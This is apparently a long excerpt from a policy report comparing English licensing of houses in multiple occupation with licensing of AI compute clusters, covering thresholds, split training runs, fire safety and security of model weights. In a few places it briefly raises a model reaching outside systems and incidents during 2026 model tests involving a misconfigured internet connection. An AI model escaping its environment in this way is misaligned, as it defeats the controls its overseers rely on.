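Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that a regulator could define the tests a licensed model must pass. A general-purpose model has no single use that a test could imitate, as a car crash test imitates a common accident. Because models are updated frequently, the regulator would also keep having to decide when one counts as new. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, likewise warn that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly.

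Narrower products are easier to license. By August 2024, the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, had approved 950 devices that use AI. It is also exploring ways to approve some later updates in advance. But Guha and colleagues note that this flexibility may not suit other uses, and that the government struggles to hire and keep technical staff.

These problems mainly concern licences for models. A cluster licence would be easier to write, because an inspector can check security and records against existing standards, but it would leave the models untested.

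In the United States, developers might also object that a model or its output is protected speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give some protection but does not rule out regulation. Lawmakers would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because after that the government could not take the interest away without a fair procedure. A licence for the building rather than the model would probably raise the speech question less directly.

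### Market concentration and regulatory capture

Guha and colleagues also worry that licensing would leave the market to a few large companies. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to the American market at $1.1 billion, and a small AI developer could not afford anything similar. A 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing reduced employment, but other studies found better service in some health care occupations after licensing began.

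Kapoor and Narayanan argue that concentration is itself a safety risk. If thousands of products use the same model, a security flaw in that model affects them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to find work.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over its regulators. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. AI companies have given critics grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and Guha and colleagues record that Microsoft proposed licences for both large models and the data centres that host them. Microsoft owns many data centres and could easily afford the cost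 of complying.

The argument that licences would concentrate the market is in tension with the argument that they would be hard to enforce, because a licence that anyone can evade will not keep many rivals out. They can both be true if law-abiding small companies give up while reckless ones carry on without a licence, as landlords predicted for housing in 2005.

The effect on small companies depends heavily on where the threshold is. Falcon, a million-dollar project, would not have needed the training licence that ControlAI proposes for developers. At 40% of its chips' top speed, its training run would have used roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of the 10²⁵ threshold. But its data centre would have needed a compute licence, because the 384 chips had a combined top speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, just above ControlAI's threshold for that licence. Supporters such as the Future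 of Life Institute, a campaign group, favour tiered licensing, which could limit the heaviest duties to the largest companies (*AI Licensing for a Better Future*).

The HMO licence also helps protect against capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board could reject an airline because it saw no need for another. An English council deciding on a licence has to consider the house and the people running it, and cannot refuse because existing landlords supply enough rooms. A cluster licence with similarly fixed tests would give incumbents less to lobby for. Singapore's competitions for limited data centre capacity are closer to the airline model, because the capacity one company wins is no longer available to the others.

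### Delayed access to new models

British opponents of AI regulation also fear that companies will withhold new models. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Smith made a similar argument in October against the government's clause on AI suppliers and supported it with figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

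GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The paper tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. The paper found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, though regulators could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study period.

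Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model ranked highest, but European developers could use it through their own software from the start. Delays became less common, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. These findings support the claim that regulation can delay releases, but they do not suggest that Britain has been missing the best models, although Smith's use of the 7% figure might imply it.

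GovAI adds that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both the widely available Claude Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. A country could therefore lose access to a model without passing any AI law of its own.

This evidence also has little bearing on a licence for clusters. Data protection law applies to services that companies offer to people in Britain, wherever the computers are. A British cluster licence would not stop a company from training a model in Texas and selling access to it in London. The larger risk is that the company would stop using British clusters.

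### Can a cluster leave more easily than a house?

Some Singapore MPs fear that licensing would drive investment to neighbouring countries, but MDDI argues that predictable rules attract investors, because data centres are expensive and last for decades.

The ministry's view has some early support. It consulted on the draft law in July (MDDI, *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill*, 2026), and in August four operators took up 200 MW of new capacity, about an eighth of the country's total. But the operators may have made their plans before they saw the draft, and Singapore has so little spare land and power that companies compete for what it offers. A country with plenty of both might find it harder to keep investors.

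Landlords who dislike licensing can sell up or let to a single family, but they cannot move the house out of the council's area. The closest equivalent to relocating is switching to a different legal category, as councils expected landlords to do under the asylum exemption.

A cluster's building, cooling and grid connection stay where they are, and an operator who waited years for that connection is unlikely to abandon it because of a modest licence. The chips can be moved, but only to another building with enough power, and export controls may limit where they go.

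The computing work can move much more easily. The two-terabyte file of weights described earlier would take less than half an hour to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer that rents chips can start its next training run abroad when its contract ends, provided that another operator has room. A company that has not yet built a cluster can choose another country even more easily. A country with a demanding licence would therefore probably lose rented work and future clusters long before its existing clusters emptied.

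Other countries may become stricter too. Thailand froze approvals in the same year as Singapore's law, and Lee reports that Spain and Australia are preparing legislation on data centres. But these measures mostly concern electricity, water and land, so they would not stop a developer from moving to avoid safety checks. Guha and colleagues expect evasion abroad to be a serious problem even if American allies adopt similar licences.

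An unsafe house no longer endangers tenants once the landlord stops letting it, although they may end up somewhere worse. But if a developer moves a training run out of Britain, people in Britain can still use the resulting model or be harmed by it, and British inspectors can no longer visit the cluster. A strict national licence could therefore leave the country with less oversight of much the same danger, unless other governments agreed to similar rules.

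## Does a size threshold catch the dangerous cases?

A size threshold means a regulator doesn't have to inspect everything, but it protects people only if most of the danger is above it. England has moved its threshold for shared houses twice since 1981, partly because the earlier ones left out so many dangerous houses. Thresholds for AI can also miss dangerous cases, and they go out of date faster because chips and training methods keep improving.

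### Floor space, 1981

The fire-escape duty that the government placed on councils in December 1981 covered only houses with at least three storeys and a combined floor area of more than 500 square metres. Ewen records that the Kilburn hostel, where ten women had died the year before, measured 226 square metres, less than half the area needed for the duty to apply.

Ewen reports that the order covered less than 2% of HMOs. According to Hansard, the minister David Curry later gave Parliament a figure of 8%, taken from research by the Campaign for Bedsit Rights. The campaign wanted wider rules, so it had little reason to exaggerate the order's coverage. On either figure, the order left out more than nine in ten HMOs.

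The estimates may differ because they defined HMOs differently. A 1991 survey estimated that England had 559,000, including 213,000 households with lodgers and 220,000 shared houses. Few in either group would have had 500 square metres of floor space. Excluding both groups would leave bedsits and hostels, with a much higher share of large buildings.

The count of fire deaths also depends on the definition. Curry's figures, which leave out student houses and families with lodgers, show 76 deaths from fire in multi-occupied houses in England and Wales in 1992. The MPs who called for licensing in 1994 put the 1992 total at 175.

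### The fire research

Early research compared HMOs with other homes, so it showed that HMOs were dangerous but not which HMOs were the most dangerous. *Fire Risk in Dwellings in Multiple Occupation* (Daxon, 1971) studied fire reports from five local authorities with many HMOs. A fire was five times as likely in an HMO as in a home with one household, and more than twice as likely to injure someone once it started. In 1996 the MP Anne Campbell told the Commons that people in HMOs were 28 times more likely to be killed or injured by fire (Hansard, 1996).

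In December 1996 the environment department hired the consultancy Entec to find out which features of an HMO make a fire more likely to start, and which make it more likely to kill. The Fire Research Station had already done a feasibility study. Entec first sought evidence from councils and others with an interest in fire safety. It planned to get its main evidence from about 90 case studies, in which it would ask the local fire brigades for their views (Hansard (1997)).

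The MP Karen Buck gave the department's findings to the Commons in July 2000 (Hansard, 2000). The risk of death by fire was six times higher in a house converted to bedsits than in a single-household home, and 16 times higher if the bedsit house had three or more storeys. Nick Raynsford, by then a minister, later told Parliament that the 1997 research had put the risk in two-storey HMOs at about a quarter of that in taller ones (Hansard). If both sets of figures use the same baseline, a two-storey HMO still carries about four times the risk of a single-household home.

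Buck also said that, according to the department's research, two-storey HMOs accounted for 48% of all HMO fire deaths. Their share can be this high despite the lower risk in each house because there are so many of them. If the other 52% of deaths happen in taller HMOs, and each two-storey house carries a quarter of the risk, there must be nearly four times as many two-storey houses. A three-storey threshold would therefore send inspectors to the houses where a visit is most likely to save a life, but leave out the houses where nearly half the deaths occur.

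About 90 case studies is a small base for a ratio as exact as 16. Taller houses also tend to hold more people, and the ratios quoted in Parliament do not separate the effect of height from that of the number of occupants. Buck thought the number of occupants mattered, since a two-storey house with eight occupants is riskier than the same house with two.

Some of her other figures are hard to reconcile with the research. She said that HMOs made up 550,000 of the country's 20 million homes but had 45% of domestic fires. That would make a fire about 29 times as likely in an HMO as in another home, which is close to Campbell's figure and far above Daxon's. The fire statistics probably counted many ordinary blocks of flats as multiple occupation, so a regulator who used them to set a threshold would have based it partly on the wrong buildings.

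### Three storeys and five people

In October 2002 the housing minister Lord Rooker told the Lords that the government would license "the properties at greatest risk", meaning houses with both at least three storeys and at least five people (Hansard (2002)). He expected a five-year licence to cost about £100.

Buck had already objected that the government's proposal would cover only about a fifth of HMOs. She described a converted flat in north-west London whose landlord had fitted a smoke alarm after months of letters and phone calls. Ten days later it went off at three in the morning, and the tenants woke the people in the burning flat below, who had no alarm. The fire service said those people would have died within another 15 minutes. The proposal would not have required a licence for the property.

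Parliament considered at least two alternatives. In May 2002 MPs debated an amendment to a bill on registration schemes that would have covered any HMO with more than two storeys or more than four adults (Hansard 2002). Because either condition was enough, the amendment would have covered a two-storey terraced house with five tenants sixteen years before licensing did.

Baroness Maddock proposed the other alternative on 3 November 2004, two weeks before the Housing Act became law. Her amendment would have lowered the threshold from five occupants to four after a year, and to three after two years. The Lords rejected it by 130 votes to 111, according to UK Parliament's *Housing Bill* (2004). The amendment kept the three-storey condition, so it would not have helped anyone in a two-storey house.

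The Act at least left the threshold to regulations, which the *Housing Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004) say were initially intended to cover three storeys and five people. Ministers could therefore change the national rule without another Act, but they took twelve years to do so.

The threshold may have changed which houses landlords let. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Extending the Mandatory Licensing of Houses in Multiple Occupation (HMO)* (2017), the official assessment of the extension, states that rogue landlords were choosing smaller buildings to avoid licensing. Greenwich council found a five-bedroom, single-storey HMO above a noodle bar. Between six and ten people slept in bunk beds in each room, up to 50 in all, without an adequate means of escape. The HMO did not need a mandatory licence because it had too few storeys.

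Arun District Council points to rising house prices as another explanation, besides avoidance, for the growth of small HMOs. Higher prices left more people renting and turned family houses into shared ones. That would have increased the number of two-storey HMOs even if no landlord had thought about the licence, and the threshold was out of date in either case.

Before changing the licensing rule, the government asked councils, landlords and others whether HMOs outside it had more fires than licensed ones. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Extending mandatory licensing of Houses in Multiple Occupation* (2016) reports that 45% said they had more, 35% said about the same and 20% said fewer. These answers are weak evidence about the risk in each house, because HMOs below the national threshold outnumbered those above it by about seven to one and would have had more fires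 in total even if every house were equally safe.

Since October 2018, a home shared by at least five people from more than one household has needed a licence, whatever the height of the building. The department estimated that this change added 160,082 properties. Landlord Today's *Mandatory HMO licensing extension to start in October* gives 177,000, but that figure seems to include about 20,000 that councils had already licensed under local schemes.

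| From | Threshold | Share of HMOs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 (duty on councils) | Three storeys and more than 500 square metres | Under 2%, or 8% |
| 2006 (licence) | Three storeys and five people | About 13% by 2016 |
| 2018 (licence) | Five people, any height | A little under half |

The department put the cost of the 2018 change at £203 million over ten years, mostly licence fees, and did not put a value on the benefits. It also considered lowering the threshold for the number of people in a home. More than half of those who answered the question wanted a different threshold, and the most popular choice was three. The department refused because that would have brought in nearly every HMO. It also saw no strong evidence of the usual problems in homes with only three sharers, although the Glasgow flat where two young men died had three tenants.

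### What counts as one house

A threshold also needs a rule about what to measure. The Unite Group, a large student landlord, owned a five-storey block in Islington with a shop on the ground floor. The block contained "cluster flats", each with four to six bedrooms around a shared kitchen and living room. Unite and the council agreed that each flat was an HMO. The council argued that each needed a licence because the block had five storeys.

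The judge disagreed. According to IFSEC Global, a fire safety news site, he held that the HMO itself must have three storeys, whatever the height of the building around it. The 2006 rules counted business floors, so the shop added one storey to each flat, but each still had only two. A top-floor resident had as far to go to reach the street as one in any five-storey house, but the national rule did not require her landlord to have a licence.

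After the 2018 change, the argument was about flats instead of storeys. In *Houses in Multiple Occupation and residential property licensing reforms* (2017), the Department for Communities and Local Government confirmed that a licence attaches to the HMO rather than the building, so one building may need several. But it limited mandatory licensing in purpose-built blocks to those with no more than two flats. Some respondents warned that a landlord could add another flat to avoid licensing. A landlord with five sharers in each flat of a purpose-built block needs two licences if the block has two flats, but none if it has three, unless the council has its own scheme.

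The government had reasons for exempting large blocks, but fifteen people in one block are not obviously safer than ten. The exemption results from what the law counts as one unit, and a law on compute clusters could create a similar exemption. A company may have four halls of chips on one campus, or nine buildings in different counties connected by fast cables, and lawmakers have to decide whether these are one cluster or several.

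### Thresholds for clusters and training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set separate thresholds for clusters and models. The order covered a cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for AI training. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

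The biological threshold is the closest of these to what Entec did for housing because, unlike the general thresholds, it adjusts the size cutoff for a feature that might make a small case dangerous. California, New York and Illinois also use a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, so about 100,000 of them reach the American cluster threshold. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, reaching the EU's training threshold in three days and the American one of 10²⁶ operations in 29.

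The next table applies the same assumptions to other proposals and laws, allowing 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

| Threshold for a site | H100 chips at that size | Time to complete 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| US order: 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Singapore's resilience licence, and private data centres in the British Bill: 10 MW | 6,700 | 14 months |
| Singapore's efficiency licence: 3 MW | 2,000 | 4 years |
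| ControlAI's compute licence: 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 79 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty: 16 chips | 16 | 495 years |

Singapore and Britain chose their figures for other purposes, so their poor match with a training threshold is not a flaw. The American order did target training, but its cluster and model thresholds were only loosely matched. A company with 90,000 H100s would have been below the cluster threshold, yet could have completed a run above the model threshold in 32 days. The government would have learned of the run from the developer's report on the model, but would not have had the cluster on its list.

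A regulator could derive the cluster threshold from the training threshold by assuming a maximum length for a training run. To catch every site that could complete 10²⁶ operations within a year, it would need to cover clusters with a top speed of at least about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a twelfth of the American figure. A cluster that fast would have about 8,000 H100s and draw 12 MW. For the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, 800 chips and little more than 1 MW would be enough.

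#### Newer chips and smaller numbers

These conversions change with every generation of chips. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the same format and needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. About 44,000 of them reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A 10 MW site can power 5,000 and could complete the 10²⁶ run in about eight and a half months, compared with fourteen months for the same site filled with H100s.

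A threshold in megawatts therefore allows more computation each time operators replace their chips. A threshold in FLOP/s avoids that problem, but it has to specify a number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and some developers now use them for much of their training. At the 8-bit speed, 50,000 H100s reach the American threshold. The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a format, so it was unclear which speed an operator near the threshold should use.

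### Splitting a run between sites

Suppose a country licenses sites of 10 MW or more, and a developer rents nine sites of 9 MW each. Each site holds 6,000 H100s and needs no licence. If all 54,000 chips work together as efficiently as a single cluster, they complete 10²⁶ operations in 54 days. The smallest site that needs a licence, at 10 MW, would take 14 months.

Communication between sites would slow the developer down, because the chips normally exchange results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange would take 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

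*DiLoCo* (2023), by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes to their weights and all start again from the result. In experiments with eight groups, the model was as good as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication.

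If each step takes 20 seconds, a round of 500 steps takes nearly three hours. A 27-minute pause after each round would lengthen the nine-site run by about 16%, from 54 days to 62. A connection ten times faster would cut the total delay to less than a day. This calculation is simplified because combining nine sets of results takes more than a single transfer, but developers can also overlap the transfer with the next round of training.

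DeepMind's experiments used small models, but in 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the American model threshold. It showed that strangers with ordinary internet connections can train a useful model together, but not that they could train a leading one.

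The evidence from large companies is more relevant to a licence. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models describes training the largest of them across several data centres. Google's private network was fast enough for the chips to exchange results at every step, so the company did not need the new method. A company that can afford nine sites can probably also afford fast connections between them.

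A licensing law can deal with split training runs by counting together all the chips that work on one run, wherever they are. The American order counted only machines in a single data centre. Adding sites together requires information about customers and workloads, because a regulator can't tell from looking at a 9 MW building that it is one of nine working on the same run. The law would need the records that Heim and colleagues want compute providers to keep, even from sites too small for a licence. English housing law has an easier task because splitting ten tenants between two houses leaves fewer people on each staircase, while a training run split between two clusters still produces the same model.

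### Falling computing needs

A model can also fall below a threshold because its developer has found a way to train it with less computation. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched some of the leading American models on many tests. According to its technical report, V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

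V3 resembles the Kilburn hostel in some ways: both were the kind of case that worried legislators, but both were well below the size threshold legislators had chosen. The comparison is limited because nobody has shown that V3 caused a disaster. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, which partly solves the problem, much as additional licensing does for HMOs.

Better training methods allow models below a fixed computation threshold to match the performance of models that once had to exceed it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two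 years. At fourteen months, the same reduction would take almost four years.

Meanwhile, the largest developers put the savings into larger training runs, so a fixed threshold continues to catch the newest models. But over time it misses more models as capable as those that led legislators to choose it. It also covers more companies, as critics of California's first bill pointed out. Raising the threshold to spare those companies would exempt more models with capabilities that were once at the frontier, while lowering it would give the regulator more companies to supervise.

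A threshold meant to oversee the few companies at the frontier should rise with their spending, but one meant to control a particular ability, such as expert help with biological weapons, should fall as training becomes more efficient. One number therefore cannot serve both aims for long. The 1981 housing order did not have this problem, because it had a single aim and a house with an unprotected staircase was as dangerous in 1991 as in 1981.

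### The evidence a threshold needs

The useful evidence for housing compared the risk on each side of a possible threshold and showed the share of deaths that each threshold would miss. A regulator could gather similar evidence for AI by running the same tests for dangerous abilities on models of many sizes, including some far below the threshold. Suppose 20 models could give substantial help with a cyberattack, and eight of them had taken fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, which is the EU's general threshold. The threshold would then miss 40% of these models, close to the share of deaths that the three-storey rule missed.

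Tests of AI models would be less conclusive than a count of fire deaths in shared houses. Developers can improve a finished model with a little extra training or more computation when it runs, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests as these methods improved. It would also need access to models whose developers had no duty to provide it.

The evidence needed to set a threshold for sites depends on what the licence is meant to prevent. For large training runs, the regulator needs to know how fast a cluster is, how long a run can last and how well separate sites can work together. Size may be a poor guide to the risk of model weights being stolen, because a few dozen chips serving a finished model hold the same weights as the cluster that trained it. A licence aimed at theft should therefore cover small sites too if they hold valuable weights.

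The regulator would also want to know how many sites are just below the threshold. If operators built ten data centres of 9 MW for every one of 11 MW, they would probably be avoiding the licence, as the housing department believed landlords were doing with two-storey houses. Grid connection records could show this before anyone switched on the chips.

Either kind of threshold needs frequent revision. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update its figures regularly, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation. English ministers had a similar power over HMOs but did not change the threshold from 2006 to 2018. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed to train a given AI model would fall by nearly two-thirds in one year and halve eighteen times in twelve years.

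## What can shared safety systems do, and who must maintain them?

A licence makes a site safer only if it requires the right equipment and someone keeps that equipment working. In a shared house, the equipment is mainly a staircase, doors and an alarm. A compute cluster needs similar fire protection, but its users also share locks, network controls and records, which several companies may manage between them.

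### How a shared house protects people from fire

English councils and fire services work from national guidance, *Housing – Fire Safety* (Thompson, 2008). LACORS, a body that coordinated councils' regulatory work, published it with the professional associations of fire chiefs and environmental health officers. The guidance is not law, and a landlord can propose other measures that protect tenants equally well. The measures it recommends are meant to warn everyone in the house early and keep an escape route free of smoke until they have left.

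Suppose a pan catches fire at night in a ground-floor bedsit of a three-storey house. The walls and ceiling should contain the fire for 30 minutes, which ordinary 12.5 mm plasterboard with a skim of plaster can do. The door should hold for as long. It has a strip that swells in the heat to close the gap around the door, a seal against smoke, and a device that shuts it behind the tenant who runs out. The staircase has the same 30-minute protection down to the front door, and nobody should keep a heater, a cooker or furniture on it. Tenants should be able to open the front door from the inside without a key.

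A heat detector in the bedsit sets off linked alarms throughout the house, which should reach at least 75 decibels at every bedhead with the doors shut. The bedsit also has its own smoke alarm, which sounds only in that room, so burnt toast doesn't wake the whole house. In the largest houses, and in some smaller ones with long or dark escape routes, battery-powered lights come on if the staircase lighting fails and normally last three hours.

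The measures have to work together. If a house has smoke detectors only along the escape route, LACORS advises against smoke seals on the bedroom doors. The seals would hold back the smoke until the fire was about to break through the door, so the alarm would sound too late. An inspector who only counted seals would wrongly mark that house down.

The same building can need different measures depending on who lives there. If five friends rent the two-storey terraced house together, linked mains-powered alarms and solid, well-fitting doors may be enough. A suitable escape window can replace a protected staircase for bedrooms up to 4.5 metres above the ground. If the landlord lets the rooms separately as bedsits, each with its own cooker, the house will usually need the full protected staircase and self-closing doors. Strangers who cook separately start more fires and are less likely to know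 who else is at home.

Someone also has to test the equipment. LACORS warns that the effectiveness of fire precautions "will only be as good as their management and maintenance". An alarm system with a control panel needs a weekly test and a service every six months, while simpler mains-powered alarms need a monthly press of the test button. Every detector should have a yearly test with artificial smoke, and the results should go into a log book. LACORS admits that much of this is impractical in a house without a caretaker, and suggests that tenants test the simpler alarms.

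### One open door

A single tenant can undo much of this protection by wedging a door open, because smoke then fills the staircase that everyone upstairs needs to escape. Propped-open fire doors helped the fire spread at Clanricarde Gardens. If each of five tenants independently remembers to close their door on nine nights out of ten, all five doors are closed on only 59% of nights. Self-closing devices remove the need to remember, but they can't close a door that has been wedged open.

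English law therefore makes one person, the manager, responsible for the shared equipment. *The Management of Houses in Multiple Occupation (England) Regulations 2006* require the manager to display their name, address and telephone number in the house. The manager must also keep the escape route clear and in good repair, keep the alarms working and make sure the stairs have usable lighting at all times.

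The regulations count the entrance door to each tenant's room as one of the "common parts" of the house. Only one tenant uses the door, but it protects everybody, so the manager must maintain it. The manager is not responsible for appliances that belong to a tenant or are otherwise outside the manager's control.

Tenants have duties too, because the manager can't be there every night. They must let the manager in at reasonable times, take care not to damage the equipment and follow reasonable instructions about preventing fires and escaping from them. Managers and tenants who fail in their duties commit an offence. LACORS recommends explaining the alarms and doors to each new tenant. It also recommends measures for tenants who ignore advice. If people steal light bulbs from the stairs, for example, the landlord should switch to a type that doesn't fit the lamps in their rooms.

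### When a data centre catches fire

The housing model applies most directly to ordinary fires. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium batteries that supplied backup power. The fire took hundreds of government services offline and, according to Jennings-Trace (2025) in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, destroyed more than 850 terabytes of data that had no backup.

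*국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the new rules that followed. Public bodies must separate lithium batteries from computers and other power equipment, keep unrelated cables out of the battery room, monitor the batteries and replace them at the end of their service life. In early 2026 officials surveyed all 1,459 public-sector computing facilities and found 56, or about 4%, without proper separation. The interior ministry recommended improvements in May and is following up on them. Where a building has no space for a separate battery room, the ministry will help move the systems to a commercial cloud.

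A licence could include these rules almost unchanged. A wall between the batteries and the servers serves much the same purpose as one between two bedsits. An inspector can check that it is there, and the building's owner can add one if it is missing.

Data can't be evacuated from a burning building as people can, so it survives only if there is already a copy elsewhere. The ministry therefore regraded about 15,000 government systems by their effect on the public, after finding that some systems important to life and safety had low grades at the time of the fire. Systems in the top grade must run in two separate data centres and recover within an hour, while those in the lowest grade have three weeks to recover.

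Backups are harder to arrange for a powerful AI model because each extra copy of the weights is another that a thief could steal. A licence condition requiring a backup at a second site, which protects a bank's records, could therefore make a model less secure unless that site is as well guarded as the first.

A licence might not have prevented the Daejeon fire, because the South Korean government ran the data centre. English law exempts shared houses run by councils and other public bodies from HMO licensing, and a similar exemption would have applied to the Daejeon centre. The government plans to close the centre by 2030.

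Other data centres have caught fire since. ServerNews' *В Южной Корее опять загорелся ЦОД и опять из-за систем электропитания* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes a fire at one in Seoul on 29 September 2026 that forced 105 people to leave and took 80 firefighters about three hours to put out. It links the fire to the power systems. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026) reports that on 3 December a government committee approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing or moving major equipment in data centres. An inspection every few years would miss the danger from such work, because it exists only while the work is going on.

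### Who controls what in a cluster

Fire protection is mostly the responsibility of whoever runs the building. Control of the other shared systems can be split between several companies, as at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built the site with outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings and installs Nvidia chips in them. OpenAI uses the computing power and had started running training and inference there by July 2025.

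Cloud companies already divide the work with their customers. Under Amazon's published "shared responsibility model", Amazon looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another. A customer that rents a basic server looks after its own operating system, data and user accounts. This resembles the division between the manager and the tenants of an HMO, but it comes from a contract rather than legislation.

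The table applies this division to a cluster whose landlord, chip owner and developer are separate companies. The exact split would depend on their contracts.

| Shared system | Harm it limits | Could an inspector test it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Sabotage; theft of chips or drives | Yes, by trying doors and checking entry logs | Landlord for the building, chip owner for its own halls |
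| Network security | Break-ins, including from one customer to another | Partly; a test attack can find weaknesses but cannot rule out others | Chip owner, with the developer responsible for its own accounts |
| Protection of model weights | Theft and misuse of the model | Partly, by checking who can copy the file and how | Mainly the developer |
| Customer identity checks | Use by banned or anonymous customers | Yes, by checking files or applying under a false name | Chip owner |
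| Usage records | Undeclared training runs; incidents nobody can trace | Yes, by comparing them with bills and electricity use | Chip owner; the landlord may hold the meter readings |
| Limits on outside connections | Rapid copying of weights; a model reaching outside systems | Yes, by trying to send data out | Chip owner and developer |
| Incident reporting | Repeated failures and slow responses | Partly; a drill tests the procedure but does not reveal hidden incidents | Whichever company notices the incident |
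| Emergency power-off | Electrical danger in a fire; a harmful program running on site | Yes, but a full test interrupts the service | Landlord for the building, chip owner for the machines |

#### Locks and weights

Fire safety and security can conflict over door locks. LACORS says an electric lock in a shared house must open if the power fails, unless someone can override it by hand. A data centre operator wants to keep intruders out during a power cut. A door that always opens from the inside but stays locked from the outside can meet both needs, if the fire and security inspectors agree on it.

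Standards for network security are less specific than those for fire doors. A company can hire an auditor to certify it under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate shows that the company assesses its risks and has a system for dealing with them, but not that its network could withstand a particular attacker.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, gives more specific advice. It sets out five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that is meant to withstand the most capable states when stealing the model is a top priority for them. It recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and limiting how many people can access them. A licence could specify one of these levels, much as a fire-door standard specifies that a door must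 resist fire for 30 minutes. Compliance would be harder to test, because a laboratory can time a fire door in a furnace but no inspector can reproduce everything a foreign intelligence service might try.

The chip owner cannot protect the weights alone. Heim and colleagues stress that the chip owner's security measures could be ineffective if the AI company neglects its own. If a thief tricks a developer's engineer into giving up a password over the phone, the thief can use a valid account to get past the chip owner's defences. The consequences may also spread to other customers, as they do to other tenants when one wedges open a fire door. AI companies that share a provider benefit from its large security budget, but they also depend on the same defences.

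#### Limits on outside connections

Because model weights are large, limiting the rate of outgoing data makes them slower to steal. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was restricting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most protected models. If a 10-gigabit connection were slowed to a thousandth of its speed, copying the two-terabyte model described earlier would take more than 18 days instead of 27 minutes, which would give the security team a much better chance of noticing.

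The slower connection could still carry about 200,000 words of text a second, so it need not stop a model from answering customers. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but even a file a quarter of the size would take more than four days to copy.

Limits on outbound data and internet access are among the easier measures to check. The inspector asks the operator to send a large dummy file out of the protected area and times the transfer. The inspector can also try to reach an outside website from a system that is supposed to have no internet access. A written policy is weak evidence that these limits work, since a misconfigured internet connection contributed to some of the 2026 incidents during model tests.

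A limit on outgoing data would hinder a training run spread over several sites, because each site has to send out its results. The operator could link the sites with fast private connections and restrict the group's connections to the outside world. All the sites would then need equally good security.

#### Records and incident reports

Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get general usage figures on request, while more detailed records stay confidential unless investigators need them. Regulators would still need a way to check that the records are complete, especially when the developer owns the chips.

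If a separate landlord supplies the electricity, its meter readings can be used to check the chip owner's records. A cluster of 10,000 chips that draws 15 MW uses 36,000 megawatt-hours in 100 days of constant work. If the owner recorded the chips as idle for half that time, the meter reading should be much lower. Meter readings can't distinguish training from inference, but they can show that somebody used far more computing power than the owner recorded.

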